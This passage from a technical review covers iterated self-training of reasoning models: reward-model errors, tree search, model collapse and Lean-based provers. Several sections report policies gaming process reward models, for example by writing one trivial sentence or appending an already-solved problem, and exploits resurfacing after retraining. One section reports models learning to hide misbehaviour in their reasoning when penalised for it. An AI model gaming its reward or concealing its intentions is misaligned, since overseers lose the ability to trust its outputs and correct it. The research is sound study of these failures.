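Neither study retrained its models on what the search found, so they show how a flawed scorer spoils a search but not how its errors affect later training. rStar-Math uses known answers to correct part of the damage before the next round, and its search guided by the PPM did much better than choosing complete solutions with an outcome model. The beam-search results still suggest that errors would accumulate on hard problems far from the reward model's training data, where sound approaches are rare and the search drops them early.

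### Policies that learn to please the scorer

Reinforcement learning exploits a reward model's errors more than search does, because the policy can learn to produce outputs the reward model overrates and isn't limited to the errors that appear among a few candidates.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, using a process reward model's score as the only reward. With Skywork's reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model is used to find the first wrong step, and this sentence contains no errors.

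To see what the Skywork model had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward on AIME 2025 from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. They estimated that 43% of the gain came from style. The rest survived rephrasing, but that does not show that the mathematics improved, since accuracy had barely changed. Low accuracy alone would prove little, because AIME is very hard for such a small policy, but here the reward rose without a comparable rise in accuracy.

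A direct attack was a misleading test of which reward model would withstand reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The small Skywork model's average score rose from 0.305 to 0.924 on problems not used in the search, while the Qwen model's score did not rise at all. Yet the Qwen model was the one that the policy learned to exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

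Other experiments produced different exploits:

- In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a supervised process reward model collapsed at around iteration 30 into empty or extremely short answers. A reward model trained without step labels held out longer before the policy exploited it too.
- In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell and the text filled with repetition. Tying each step's reward more closely to the final result prevented this.
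- In *ScalePRM* (2025), the policy attempted the given problem and then appended a different problem that was already solved. The reward models gave the whole text full marks, in some runs after only 50–100 steps.

*ScalePRM* also shows that learned process rewards can succeed. It required responses to contain exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. Under these rules, training with a reward model that wrote out its reasoning before judging the steps produced a better policy than training with known answers on every benchmark tested.

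None of these experiments involved MCTS or repeated rounds of search and retraining. rStar-Math also puts much less optimization pressure on its reward model, since it uses the PPM to choose among steps and then trains the policy to imitate only traces with the right answer. An empty solution would earn −1 in rStar-Math. The experiments still show that these reward models have large errors, which a policy can find without being instructed to.

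Removing a flawed reward may not fully remove what the policy learned from it. In an experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), 80 steps of training on a sound reward reduced the rate at which a model exploited its original, flawed reward from 0.40 to 0.03. When the flawed reward returned, the model was exploiting it steadily again within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. In a loop that keeps training the same policy, as ReST-MCTS* does, a better reward model might suppress an exploit for a round without erasing it, a problem that restarting from the base model avoids.

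### KataGo's blind spots

Go provides a way to test which errors remain after a much longer training loop. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself with MCTS, as AlphaZero did. It trained with perfect knowledge of the rules and an exact result for every game, and it became stronger than any human player.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presents a trained opponent that beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The most effective attack leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which it fails to protect from capture. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

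More search did not remove the weakness, because the same network evaluated most of the positions that the search reached. Silver and colleagues' point about averaging applies to errors that differ from position to position, but when a network misjudges ring-shaped groups in general, thousands of its evaluations contain the same mistake. Self-play did not remove the weakness either, presumably because neither side had learned to exploit it, so the games seldom contained the positions needed to correct it.

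KataGo's developer then added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from the new attacks, and another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Both win rates were lower than those against the original program, so the defence helped, but it corrected known examples faster than the underlying misjudgment.

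The comparison with mathematics is limited because no trained opponent searches for a reasoning model's weaknesses, and the model trains on a fixed set of human and synthetic problems, whereas KataGo trains only on its own games. But rStar-Math ran for four rounds with a noisier signal than KataGo had. Rising accuracy on ordinary test problems is weak evidence that its reward model would judge unusual reasoning correctly.

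### When the model is its own judge

When a training loop has no known answers, a common substitute is majority voting. The policy writes many solutions to each problem, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and reinforcement learning rewards the solutions that agree with it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

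Suppose a wrong answer has a 40% probability and the right one 30%, with the rest spread over other answers. If each update doubles the odds of the majority answer, three updates raise the wrong answer to 84% and reduce the right one to 8%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each update also makes the next vote more decisive, so the feedback loop becomes harder to correct. The paper finds that wrong majorities are much more common on difficult questions, and it proposes giving more weight to solutions that pass an external tool's check.

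*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's accuracy fell to zero when it was trained on AIME 2025 problems. Nearly all of its majority-vote labels were wrong at the start, and the share of its solutions that agreed with the majority rose towards 100% during training. On another test, drawing 64 solutions for each vote instead of 16 made training steadier by reducing chance variation. A larger vote cannot help when the model's most likely answer is wrong, because it only makes that answer more likely to win.

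A policy rewarded for agreement among its own solutions can also learn to give the same answer whether or not it is correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions ended up giving the final answer 0 to unrelated problems. Its written reasoning still reached the correct results, such as 68.4 grams, but the model then replaced them with 0. All its solutions received the full reward because they agreed.

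The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes training runs rewarded by majority vote that improve at first and collapse later. It also describes safeguards that reduce the problem but leave the reward dependent on the model's own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more favourable and argues that majority votes can stand in for verified rewards under some conditions. It examines whether the errors in the votes across a batch of problems have a component in common. Errors that point in different directions largely cancel when training averages over the batch, while errors that share a direction add up. The same distinction between independent and correlated errors applies to reward models.

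These voting experiments did not use tree search, but several tree-search methods also rely on the model's own evaluations. AlphaLLM uses its reward models to select the training trace, and Chain of Preference Optimization takes its preferences from the policy's ratings of its own steps. Both papers reported gains, over at most a few rounds. These methods might eventually collapse in the same way, but the evidence for that comes from other kinds of training.

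### Outside verdicts, fresh traces and human checks

*CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of an outside judge. It trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for eight rounds to trace effects back to causes in three fields: faults in building ventilation systems, medical diagnosis and legal analysis. The model writes its own problems and several competing solutions to each. A fixed rule engine, called the oracle, certifies the problems and checks individual steps. When solutions disagree, the model proposes a test to distinguish them, and the oracle runs it. Disagreements determine what to check, but reward depends only on the oracle's verdicts. If a question lies outside its rules, the oracle abstains and the model neither gains nor loses reward.

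On a fixed set of ventilation problems, the share of solutions with both a correct conclusion and valid reasoning rose from 41.3% to 92.1%. A comparison loop that rewarded only conclusions peaked in the third round and then got worse, with the rate of steps that broke a rule rising from 4.1% to 47.3%.

The final test is the best available evidence that false positives can build up over repeated rounds when training rewards only the answer. Averaged over the three fields, the untrained model reached the right conclusion in 37.6% of cases, and did so with valid reasoning in 26.3%. After training on conclusions alone, the figures were 73.1% and 32.2%. The share of right conclusions without fully valid reasoning therefore rose from about 30% to 56%. With CoEvo it was about 6%. However, the loop used reinforcement learning without MCTS, and conclusions in these fields may be easier to guess than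 answers in mathematics.

On the ventilation test, CoEvo scored 92.7% for valid reasoning with a fixed-rule oracle as the judge. The score fell by 4.4 points when a learned process reward model replaced the oracle, and by 13.9 points when voting among the model's own solutions replaced it. Steps on which the solutions agreed were still wrong 7–11% of the time, and voting could not detect those errors.

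Each of the three versions of the oracle took experts between 28 and 62 hours to build, for 58 to 186 rules, and the oracle is limited to what experts can write down. The rules came from the same bodies of knowledge as the test cases, which favours the method. But when Zhang, Wang and Liu rescored the medical results with rules from an independent source, the score changed by only 1.1 points.

Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on traces from the current policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's preferences, but used a stronger reward model in place of people to supply the preferences. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting the policy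 from its original weights each round, as rStar-Math does, was the most robust choice but made optimization less flexible. The new labels in this experiment came from the stronger model, which was outside the training loop, so new traces labelled partly by the old reward model may correct less of its error.

Fresh traces also keep the reward model matched to the policy it guides. *ReST-RL* (2025) pairs each value model with the policy that generated its MCTS training traces, because the chance of success from a given step depends on which policy completes the reasoning. This pairing removes one source of error but does not correct mistakes that both models share.

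Researchers can check whether the feedback is doing damage by testing reward models on human-checked steps that are kept out of training. Final answers do not show whether a reward model misses wrong steps in solutions with right answers. Guan and colleagues judged each round's PPM by the final answers it helped to find. Testing all four PPMs on the same human-checked solutions would show whether they became better at detecting errors as accuracy rose. With 400 faulty solutions, a detection rate near 50% would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a serious decline. The test would not fix the problem, and it would become unreliable once researchers used it to select models.

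### Pressure on the reasoning text

People who oversee a reasoning model often read its reasoning to learn why it acted as it did. When a reward model scores that reasoning, training can push the model to change how it writes it. The rephrasing test by Tiwari and colleagues shows how much of a score can depend on wording, and a policy that learns the preferred wording may become harder to check.

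Experiments in 2025 found that when training penalises a model for openly writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intention and continue to misbehave. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, during reinforcement learning. A search guided by a process reward model cannot keep the reasoning from the grader in this way, because the reward model has to read the steps to score them. The first two rounds of rStar-Math came closer to this separation, since only the results of rollouts determined the Q-values.

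## How the range of solutions narrows over rounds

A policy can get worse with training even if every selected trace is correct. Each round keeps some of the policy's correct solutions, and the next policy learns only from those. Over several rounds, the policy may end up solving each problem in fewer ways. It may improve mainly on problems it could already solve within a few attempts, and lose the ability to solve harder ones. It may also get worse at kinds of problems that are not in the training set.

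These losses can occur separately. A policy that stops using geometry on a problem may still solve it every time with algebra. The loss appears only on other problems where geometry is the only practical approach.

### Better at one attempt, worse at many

Accuracy with a single attempt, pass@1, can hide the loss of hard problems. If a policy solves a problem with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

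pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard, and training changes the policy's chances as follows:

| | p on easy problems | p on hard problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 30% | 91% |
| After training | 0.90 | 0.01 | 45.5% | 57% |

Pass@1 rises because the gain on the easy problems is much larger than the loss on the hard ones. Pass@16 falls because the policy was already almost certain to solve the easy problems within 16 attempts, leaving little gain there to offset the loss on the hard ones.

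The second measure may matter more for a training loop, because hard problems that the policy rarely solves drop out of the training data. The next policy then gets less practice on them.

Pass@k depends only on p, the probability that a sampled solution is correct, so it can't show whether the correct solutions to a problem have become less varied. A policy that solves a problem half the time has the same pass@k whether its correct solutions use one method or five. Researchers have to compare the solutions themselves to detect a loss of variety.

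### What finite sampling removes

Keeping only a few solutions reduces variety even when the choice is random. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyse this with an idealized model. Applied to one problem, it treats the possible solutions as a list of types, where type i has probability q_i. Each round draws N random samples, and the next policy reproduces exactly the frequencies among them. The measure of diversity is

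V = 1 − Σ q_i²

This is the chance that two randomly drawn solutions belong to different types. Its expected value after one round is

E[V_new] = (1 − 1/N) · V

To see why, draw two solutions from the new policy. With probability 1/N, both are copies of the same sample, so they have the same type. Otherwise they are copies of two separate samples, which differ in type with probability V.

rStar-Math trains on at most two traces per problem. With N = 2, expected diversity halves every round. If a problem starts with four equally common methods, V is 0.75, and after four rounds its expected value is about 0.05. With ten traces per problem, the limit in ReST-EM, it would still be 0.49.

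Two traces per problem is an extreme case, and a real loop should lose much less variety. If a method is missing from the two traces for one problem, the policy may still learn it from the traces for thousands of similar problems. Fine-tuning also doesn't make a policy copy the training frequencies exactly. Zenil and colleagues claim their formula only for neutral resampling, not for neural networks in general.

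However, rStar-Math selects traces by average Q-value rather than at random, and this favours methods that the policy already carries out reliably. Suppose a problem has an algebraic solution that the policy finishes correctly 90% of the time once it has begun, and a geometric one that it finishes correctly 30% of the time. The first steps then have Q-values of about 0.8 and −0.4, so both selected traces will probably be algebraic. Training on these traces makes the next policy more reliable at algebra, which raises the Q-values of algebraic steps further.

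Drawing more samples does not remove this narrowing. If selection doubles the odds of one method over another in every round, a 60:40 split becomes 96:4 after four rounds, however many traces each round keeps.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the general form of this problem widely known as model collapse. The paper describes a series of models, each trained on data generated by the previous one. The models first lose rare kinds of output, then converge on a narrow range that has little in common with the original data. The main cause is finite sampling. An output with a probability of 1 in M has about a 37% chance of being absent from M samples. If it is absent, a model that reproduces those samples exactly can never generate it again.

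Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When later generations trained on none of the original data, perplexity on the original test text rose from 20 to 28. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well. Performance declined only slightly when every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, but these models trained for twice as many epochs.

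Later generations of the model mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. Errors therefore accumulated while the range of ordinary outputs narrowed.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) disputes the assumption that new data replace the old. In its experiments, collapse no longer occurred when models trained on a growing collection of real and generated data.

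The resampling model shows how accumulation limits the damage. Suppose the training set begins with N samples, each round adds N more, and the next policy reproduces the frequencies in the whole collection. When the collection already holds t batches, the next batch changes expected diversity by a factor of

1 − 1 / (N(t + 1)²)

The factor approaches 1 quickly because each new batch is a smaller share of the collection. With N = 2, expected diversity is still 78% of its starting value after four rounds and never falls below about 72%. If each batch instead replaces the last one, only 6% is left after four rounds, and diversity eventually disappears.

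### What a check on the answers changes

The model-collapse experiments did not check the quality of the generated text, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves the filtering of generated data to future work. A reasoning loop with known answers discards traces that reach wrong answers, so each round adds information from outside the policy. The policy can therefore improve on its own output, which it could not do by only copying that output.

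*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop of this kind, treating each round as fitting the model to its own accepted answers. A better model gets more answers accepted, which gives the next round more training data and can improve the model further. The paper's lower bound on accuracy rises from round to round only if the problems are neither too hard nor too easy for the starting model, and even then it levels off below 100%.

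The bound applies to the average reward, which is pass@1 when answers are scored right or wrong, so a loop can satisfy it while its solutions become more alike. An answer check scores all correct traces equally, so it cannot restore a correct method that has disappeared from the samples. With unlimited samples and perfect training, filtering by correctness alone would leave the proportions among correct traces unchanged. The range narrows because the loop takes a limited number of traces and favors some correct traces over others.

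### Self-improvement reversal

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) looked for all three losses in loops without tree search. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on worked solutions, then had each model write 50 solutions per training problem in every round. One version of the loop used SFT on the correct solutions, another used DPO on pairs of correct and wrong ones, and a third alternated between the two.

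Pass@1 generally rose, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B went from 61.8% to a best score of 68.9% with SFT, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with both. Wu, Li and Liu ran three more tests on the Mistral models and found that other abilities got worse as pass@1 improved, which they call self-improvement reversal.

The first test took the problems that a later model solved and the first model, the one fine-tuned on the worked solutions, did not. Given 64 attempts at each, the first model solved nearly all of them at least once. Extra attempts should have helped little if the problems had been beyond it, so the loop had mainly made the model choose correct answers that it could already produce.

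This evidence is weaker for CommonsenseQA than for GSM8K and MATH. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Lucky guesses are much less likely on the other two datasets. The test also covers only problems that the later model newly solved, so it does not show whether that model lost the ability to solve others.

For the second test, Wu, Li and Liu compared 50 solutions to the same problem by their wording, their meaning, and the equations they contained. Diversity fell over the rounds on all three measures and under all three training methods. It fell among wrong solutions as well as correct ones. DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than SFT.

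The third test measured how well models trained on GSM8K solved algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. SFT, alone or alternating with DPO, made the models worse at these problems over the rounds. DPO alone made them better on average, but the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. Wu, Li and Liu suggest that the loss of diversity may cause the weaker transfer to new problems, but their experiment shows only that the two happened together.

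### Fifteen rounds measured

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, followed a longer loop and measured both pass@k and the variety of correct solutions. They ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. In R-Zero, a model writes its own questions and answers them, with majority votes as labels. At five points in the loop, they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out mathematics problems. The last column is the number of distinct correct solutions divided by the total number of correct solutions.

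| Round | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Distinct correct solutions per problem | Distinct share of correct solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.70 | 81 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 74.6 | 2.74 | 81 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.64 | 77 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.09 | 68 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.41 | 61 |

Pass@1 and pass@8 rose together until the fourth round and then fell together, so this loop did not improve one at the expense of the other. Lower accuracy explains part of the drop in distinct correct solutions. But the correct solutions also became more alike, starting between the third and fourth rounds, while accuracy was still rising.

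Majority-vote labels may explain much of the later decline, because repeatedly training on them also reinforces wrong answers. The decline would be less likely if the correct answers were known. However, Wang, Li and colleagues report a similar rise, plateau and fall in all six self-training methods they followed for 15 rounds.

### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens them

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new reasoning abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues for the second view, reporting that the set of problems a model can solve often shrinks as RLVR training progresses and that the base model could already produce the reasoning paths the trained model uses. Six popular RLVR algorithms performed similarly in this respect. Distillation, in which a model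 learns from a stronger one's solutions, could add new reasoning patterns.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, by contrast, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the trained model solves it half the time. The base model could already produce the solution, so training only made it more likely. But the base model would have less than a 3% chance of finding it in 256 attempts, so for most purposes the trained model can do something new.

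Allowing more attempts does not fully settle the question, because it also makes a model more likely to reach the right answer by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. A fair comparison with many attempts therefore has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

Tree search could affect this dispute because it builds a solution from steps chosen separately. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the policy writes each one correctly only 10% of the time. It would then write a complete solution about once in ten billion attempts. A search that tries 16 candidates per step and always recognises a correct one when it appears would find a solution 13% of the time. Training on that solution could teach the policy something it would almost never have written in a single attempt, even though it could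 write every step. The chance is lower with a real reward model, since the search will sometimes follow the wrong candidate.

In rStar-Math, a much larger model generated the first round's traces, which made that round distillation. Any new kinds of reasoning in the final policy could have come from that model instead of from the search.

### A run that rose and collapsed

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, reports a much more abrupt failure. Lin trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, with a reward of 1 if the program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. Pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The problems and the reward did not change during the run.

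The training used REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning method, without tree search. The graph shows a single run, but Lin saw smaller rises and falls in repeated shorter runs. In ten-run chains of 20 steps each, accuracy fell by about 17 points on average from a run's peak to its end. Using GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, left that drop almost unchanged.

Lin interprets the collapse as narrowing, in which training first strengthens useful habits and then concentrates on a few brittle patterns that happened to earn reward. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment did not measure diversity during training. Narrowing alone cannot explain a fall to zero. A policy that always wrote the same correct program for each problem would still pass, so the policy must have moved towards programs that fail.

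Chen, Wang and Qu observe in their survey that self-training works when answers can be checked and degrades otherwise. Lin's run degraded even though tests checked every program. A reliable check is therefore not enough to keep training stable, at least for REINFORCE.

The loop in rStar-Math is less prone to this kind of failure because its training traces are fixed before each round of fine-tuning starts. A policy that updates continuously on its latest samples can go wrong within a single run, and each bad update affects the next samples.

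### What tree search changes

The experiments by Wu, Li and Liu, by Wang, Li and colleagues, and by Lin were all on loops without tree search, so their implications for MCTS have to be inferred from how the search works. Some parts of the search should widen the range of solutions, while others should narrow it.

Plain sampling keeps drawing the same common opening steps, while the exploration bonus in UCT pushes the search towards others. Extra rollouts on unsolved problems, as in rStar-Math's fourth round, also add harder problems to the training set.

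Selection narrows the range of solutions. The two top-scoring traces often share their early steps, where the method is usually chosen, so keeping only those two may lose the other correct methods in the tree. DPO on step pairs could narrow the policy further. If a sound but difficult step has a lower Q-value than an easy one, training makes the difficult step less likely.

The reward model may add to this narrowing. As the policy uses fewer methods, the reward model is trained on fewer examples of the others and may score them less accurately. A search that relies on those scores will then abandon unusual approaches earlier, which produces even fewer examples for the next round. The work on reward-model errors described earlier does not measure this feedback.

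The share of training problems that a search solves is a poor substitute for pass@k, because it depends on the search budget and the reward model as well as the policy. A more direct test would use each round's policy without search, sample the same number of solutions to the same held-out problems, and count the problems solved and the distinct correct methods. If pass@1 rose over the rounds while pass@64 fell, training would mainly be making the policy more reliable on problems it could already solve.

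### Slowing the loss

Keeping old data is the remedy with the most theoretical support. Besides the accumulation result, Zenil and colleagues analyse training sets that mix the model's output with data from a fixed reference. Without sampling noise, a constant 10% share of reference data removes 88% of the model's distance from the reference in 20 rounds. The share can shrink over time and still bring the distance to zero in the limit, if it shrinks slowly enough. A share of 1/(t + 2) in round t does this, but a share of 1/(t + 2)² leaves part of the distance permanently.

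In a reasoning loop, the reference could be human-written solutions or, if there are none, traces saved from earlier rounds. Weaker policies and reward models produced those traces, so more of them may be false positives. A loop could recheck them with the latest reward model, but that would reintroduce that model's bias toward some correct traces over others.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, add that how a model generates its data also matters. A low sampling temperature or a small set of candidates removes rare outputs before selection. Raising the temperature is also risky, since in STaR it produced more correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

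Restarting fine-tuning from the base model in each round, as Guan and colleagues do, should restore some of the variety that earlier rounds removed from the weights. But the latest policy still generates the new training traces, so restarting cannot bring back a solution method that no longer appears in them.

Lin's run gives some evidence that the starting point matters. Lin continued training for 20 steps from three saved versions of the model. The version from the peak at step 50 ended at 81%, the one from step 100 at 77%, and the one from step 150 at zero. Going back to an earlier version may therefore work when more training from a damaged one does not, but this comparison rests on a single original run.

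A penalty for drifting from a reference model was less useful. In three consecutive runs of 50 steps, training without a penalty ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. With a strong penalty, it ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin thinks the penalty kept each new run close to the damaged model from the previous run.

Limiting the number of traces per problem, as in ReST-EM, helps balance easy and hard problems in the training data. But a very low limit, such as two, speeds up the loss of variety among the solutions to each problem. A higher limit for hard problems than for easy ones might be a reasonable compromise.

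Liu and colleagues prove that moving from easy to hard problems over the rounds can give a better guarantee than training on a fixed mixture. This result requires difficulty levels that are moderately far apart, and it also depends on the starting model and the number of samples. Liu and colleagues report supporting experiments on GSM8K and other mathematics problems.

R-Zero rewards its question writer most for questions on which about half the answers agree with the majority, and reduces the reward for near-duplicates in the same batch. Its accuracy still fell from the fourth round onwards.

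R-Diverse, a variant of R-Zero, adds stronger measures against repetitive training data. In tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks with R-Diverse and 48.9% with R-Zero. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.5% with R-Diverse and 54.7% with R-Zero, but on AIME 2025 it did worse with R-Diverse, scoring 12.1% against 19.0%. These scores measure accuracy, not how much variety the method preserved.

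A search tree records where two traces separate, which makes it simple to select for variety. A loop could keep the highest-scoring trace and the highest-scoring one that separates from it early. The benefit would need testing, because the second trace would often have a lower average Q-value, and two traces can separate early just by wording the same method differently.

Wang, Li and colleagues stop training when a new round adds little to the previous one. To measure this, they train a small language model on one round's questions and solutions and test how well it predicts the next round's. The information gain is the difference in the model's average prediction loss between the two rounds. Training stops once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two consecutive rounds.

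Across six self-training methods, this stopping rule raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of what the best checkpoint would have given. It needs no held-out problems with known answers. In the paper's own system, the rule added 2.3 points on the mathematics benchmarks, and giving more weight to novel examples added another 1.1.

More familiar signs of collapse, such as the falling entropy and fewer distinct word sequences listed by Xie and Hu, worked less well in the R-Zero run. Wang, Li and colleagues found that policy entropy and two measures of varied wording fluctuated without reflecting the fall in the number of distinct correct solutions, so a model can keep varying its wording while using fewer methods.

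Lin tested an early-stopping rule in which each run starts from the previous run's best checkpoint and lasts at most three steps longer than the previous run took to reach it. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25%. After ten runs, it averaged 22.2% with the rule and 11.8% without it, so early stopping prevented about three quarters of the loss but produced no lasting improvement. GRPO reached 20.7% without early stopping but only 17.0% with it, because one of the three chains fell to zero in its last run.

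## The loop with a proof checker as judge

Comparing a solution with a known answer checks only its last line, so traces with faulty reasoning can still enter the training data. In formal mathematics, a program checks every line. Provers trained with tree search therefore run much the same loop as rStar-Math, but with a far better judge of finished proofs. Their results help show which of the loop's problems come from the judge.

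### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) introduces it with a small theorem: for natural numbers a and b, given the hypothesis b = 0, the goal is a − b = a. A proof is a series of commands called tactics. One tactic replaces b with 0, and Lean returns the remaining goal, a − 0 = a. A second tactic simplifies this and leaves no goals. If a tactic doesn't apply, Lean returns an error. When the proof is finished, a part of Lean called the kernel checks that it establishes the statement.

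Some tactics split a goal into several. To prove that n · m is zero exactly when n or m is zero, a prover can treat zero and non-zero values of each number separately, which makes four goals. The search needs only one successful tactic for each goal, but it must prove every goal that the tactic leaves. It can usually work on these goals independently, but not when they share an undecided value. For example, proving 2 ≤ 5 through an unknown middle number leaves the goals 2 ≤ ? and ? ≤ 5, where ? stands for the same number in both.

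Unlike the code check in rStar-Math, Lean verifies that each step follows from the ones before it.

### What still depends on a learned score

Lean takes over two of the three judgments in the loop:

| Decision | With known answers | With Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a step enters the tree | The code runs, or there is no check | Lean can apply the tactic |
| Whether a finished trace counts | The final answer matches | The kernel accepts the whole proof |
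| Which branch to explore next | A reward model, rollout results or both | A value network, or the policy's own probabilities |

NanoProof is an open system that closely follows the search of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. NanoProof's value network predicts how far a goal is from a finished proof. A proof earns a reward of −d, where d is the number of tactics on its longest branch. If one tactic splits a goal into two parts that need 2 and 5 more tactics, d is 6 although the proof has 8 tactics. The reward is therefore higher for short proofs and for proofs that split into independent parts.

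An error in the value network can send the search down a poor branch and make it miss a proof that the policy could have found, but the proof checker will still reject any invalid proof. The policy trains only on tactics from verified proofs, so it is not rewarded for producing goals that the value network overrates.

A proof checker also makes the labels more accurate. The any-success rule mislabelled many steps in ordinary written reasoning, but here its positive labels are always correct, because a single completed proof shows that the goal it started from is provable. Failure to find a proof is still weak evidence that none exists, since the policy may have missed one.

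Lean also accepts steps that are valid but useless. In one proof that NanoProof found, 27 of the 30 tactics were unnecessary. Kripner and Straka remove such tactics before training, because the policy would otherwise learn to imitate them. They delete tactics one at a time and check whether the rest of the proof still works. In a typical run, this shortened 59% of the proofs with more than one tactic.

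### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a pretrained language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

Few people write formal mathematics, so the first task was to produce enough statements to prove. DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean statements, without proofs. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the *Nature* paper, this produced 80 million formal statements, roughly 80 per problem.

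AlphaProof then searches for a proof or a disproof of each statement. A disproof is a proof that the statement is false, and Lean checks it in the same way. If a translation error turns a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof cannot prove it but can still learn from the disproof. A wrong reference answer in rStar-Math does more damage, because rStar-Math then marks correct reasoning as wrong.

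AlphaProof's search also differs from AlphaZero's in that it runs once for the whole theorem, whereas AlphaZero searches again before every chess move. AlphaProof can therefore return to a goal and sample more tactics, so a good tactic missing from the first few samples may still enter the tree. Every verified proof or disproof becomes training data, and the improved network guides later searches.

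For hard problems, AlphaProof continues this training at test time. It generates variations of the problem, tries to prove or disprove them, and trains on the results until it finds a full solution to the original. This probably helps because some variations are easy enough to solve, while the original gives no reward until it is solved. The labels come from Lean, so this training avoids the main danger of majority voting, which is reinforcing a wrong answer.

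DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. It scored 21 points by solving three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal level and one point below gold.

The comparison with contestants is loose. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For these, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers before AlphaProof looked for a proof. A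 wrong candidate wastes computation but cannot lead to a valid proof, so a learned guess does little harm at this step.

AlphaProof also used an enormous amount of computation. Kripner and Straka list 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip) for translating the problems, 80,000 for the main training, and 500 per problem for test-time training. The main training alone would take one chip about 219 years. Test-time training on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a standard set of formalized competition and undergraduate problems, would add 122,000 TPU-days, more than the main training.

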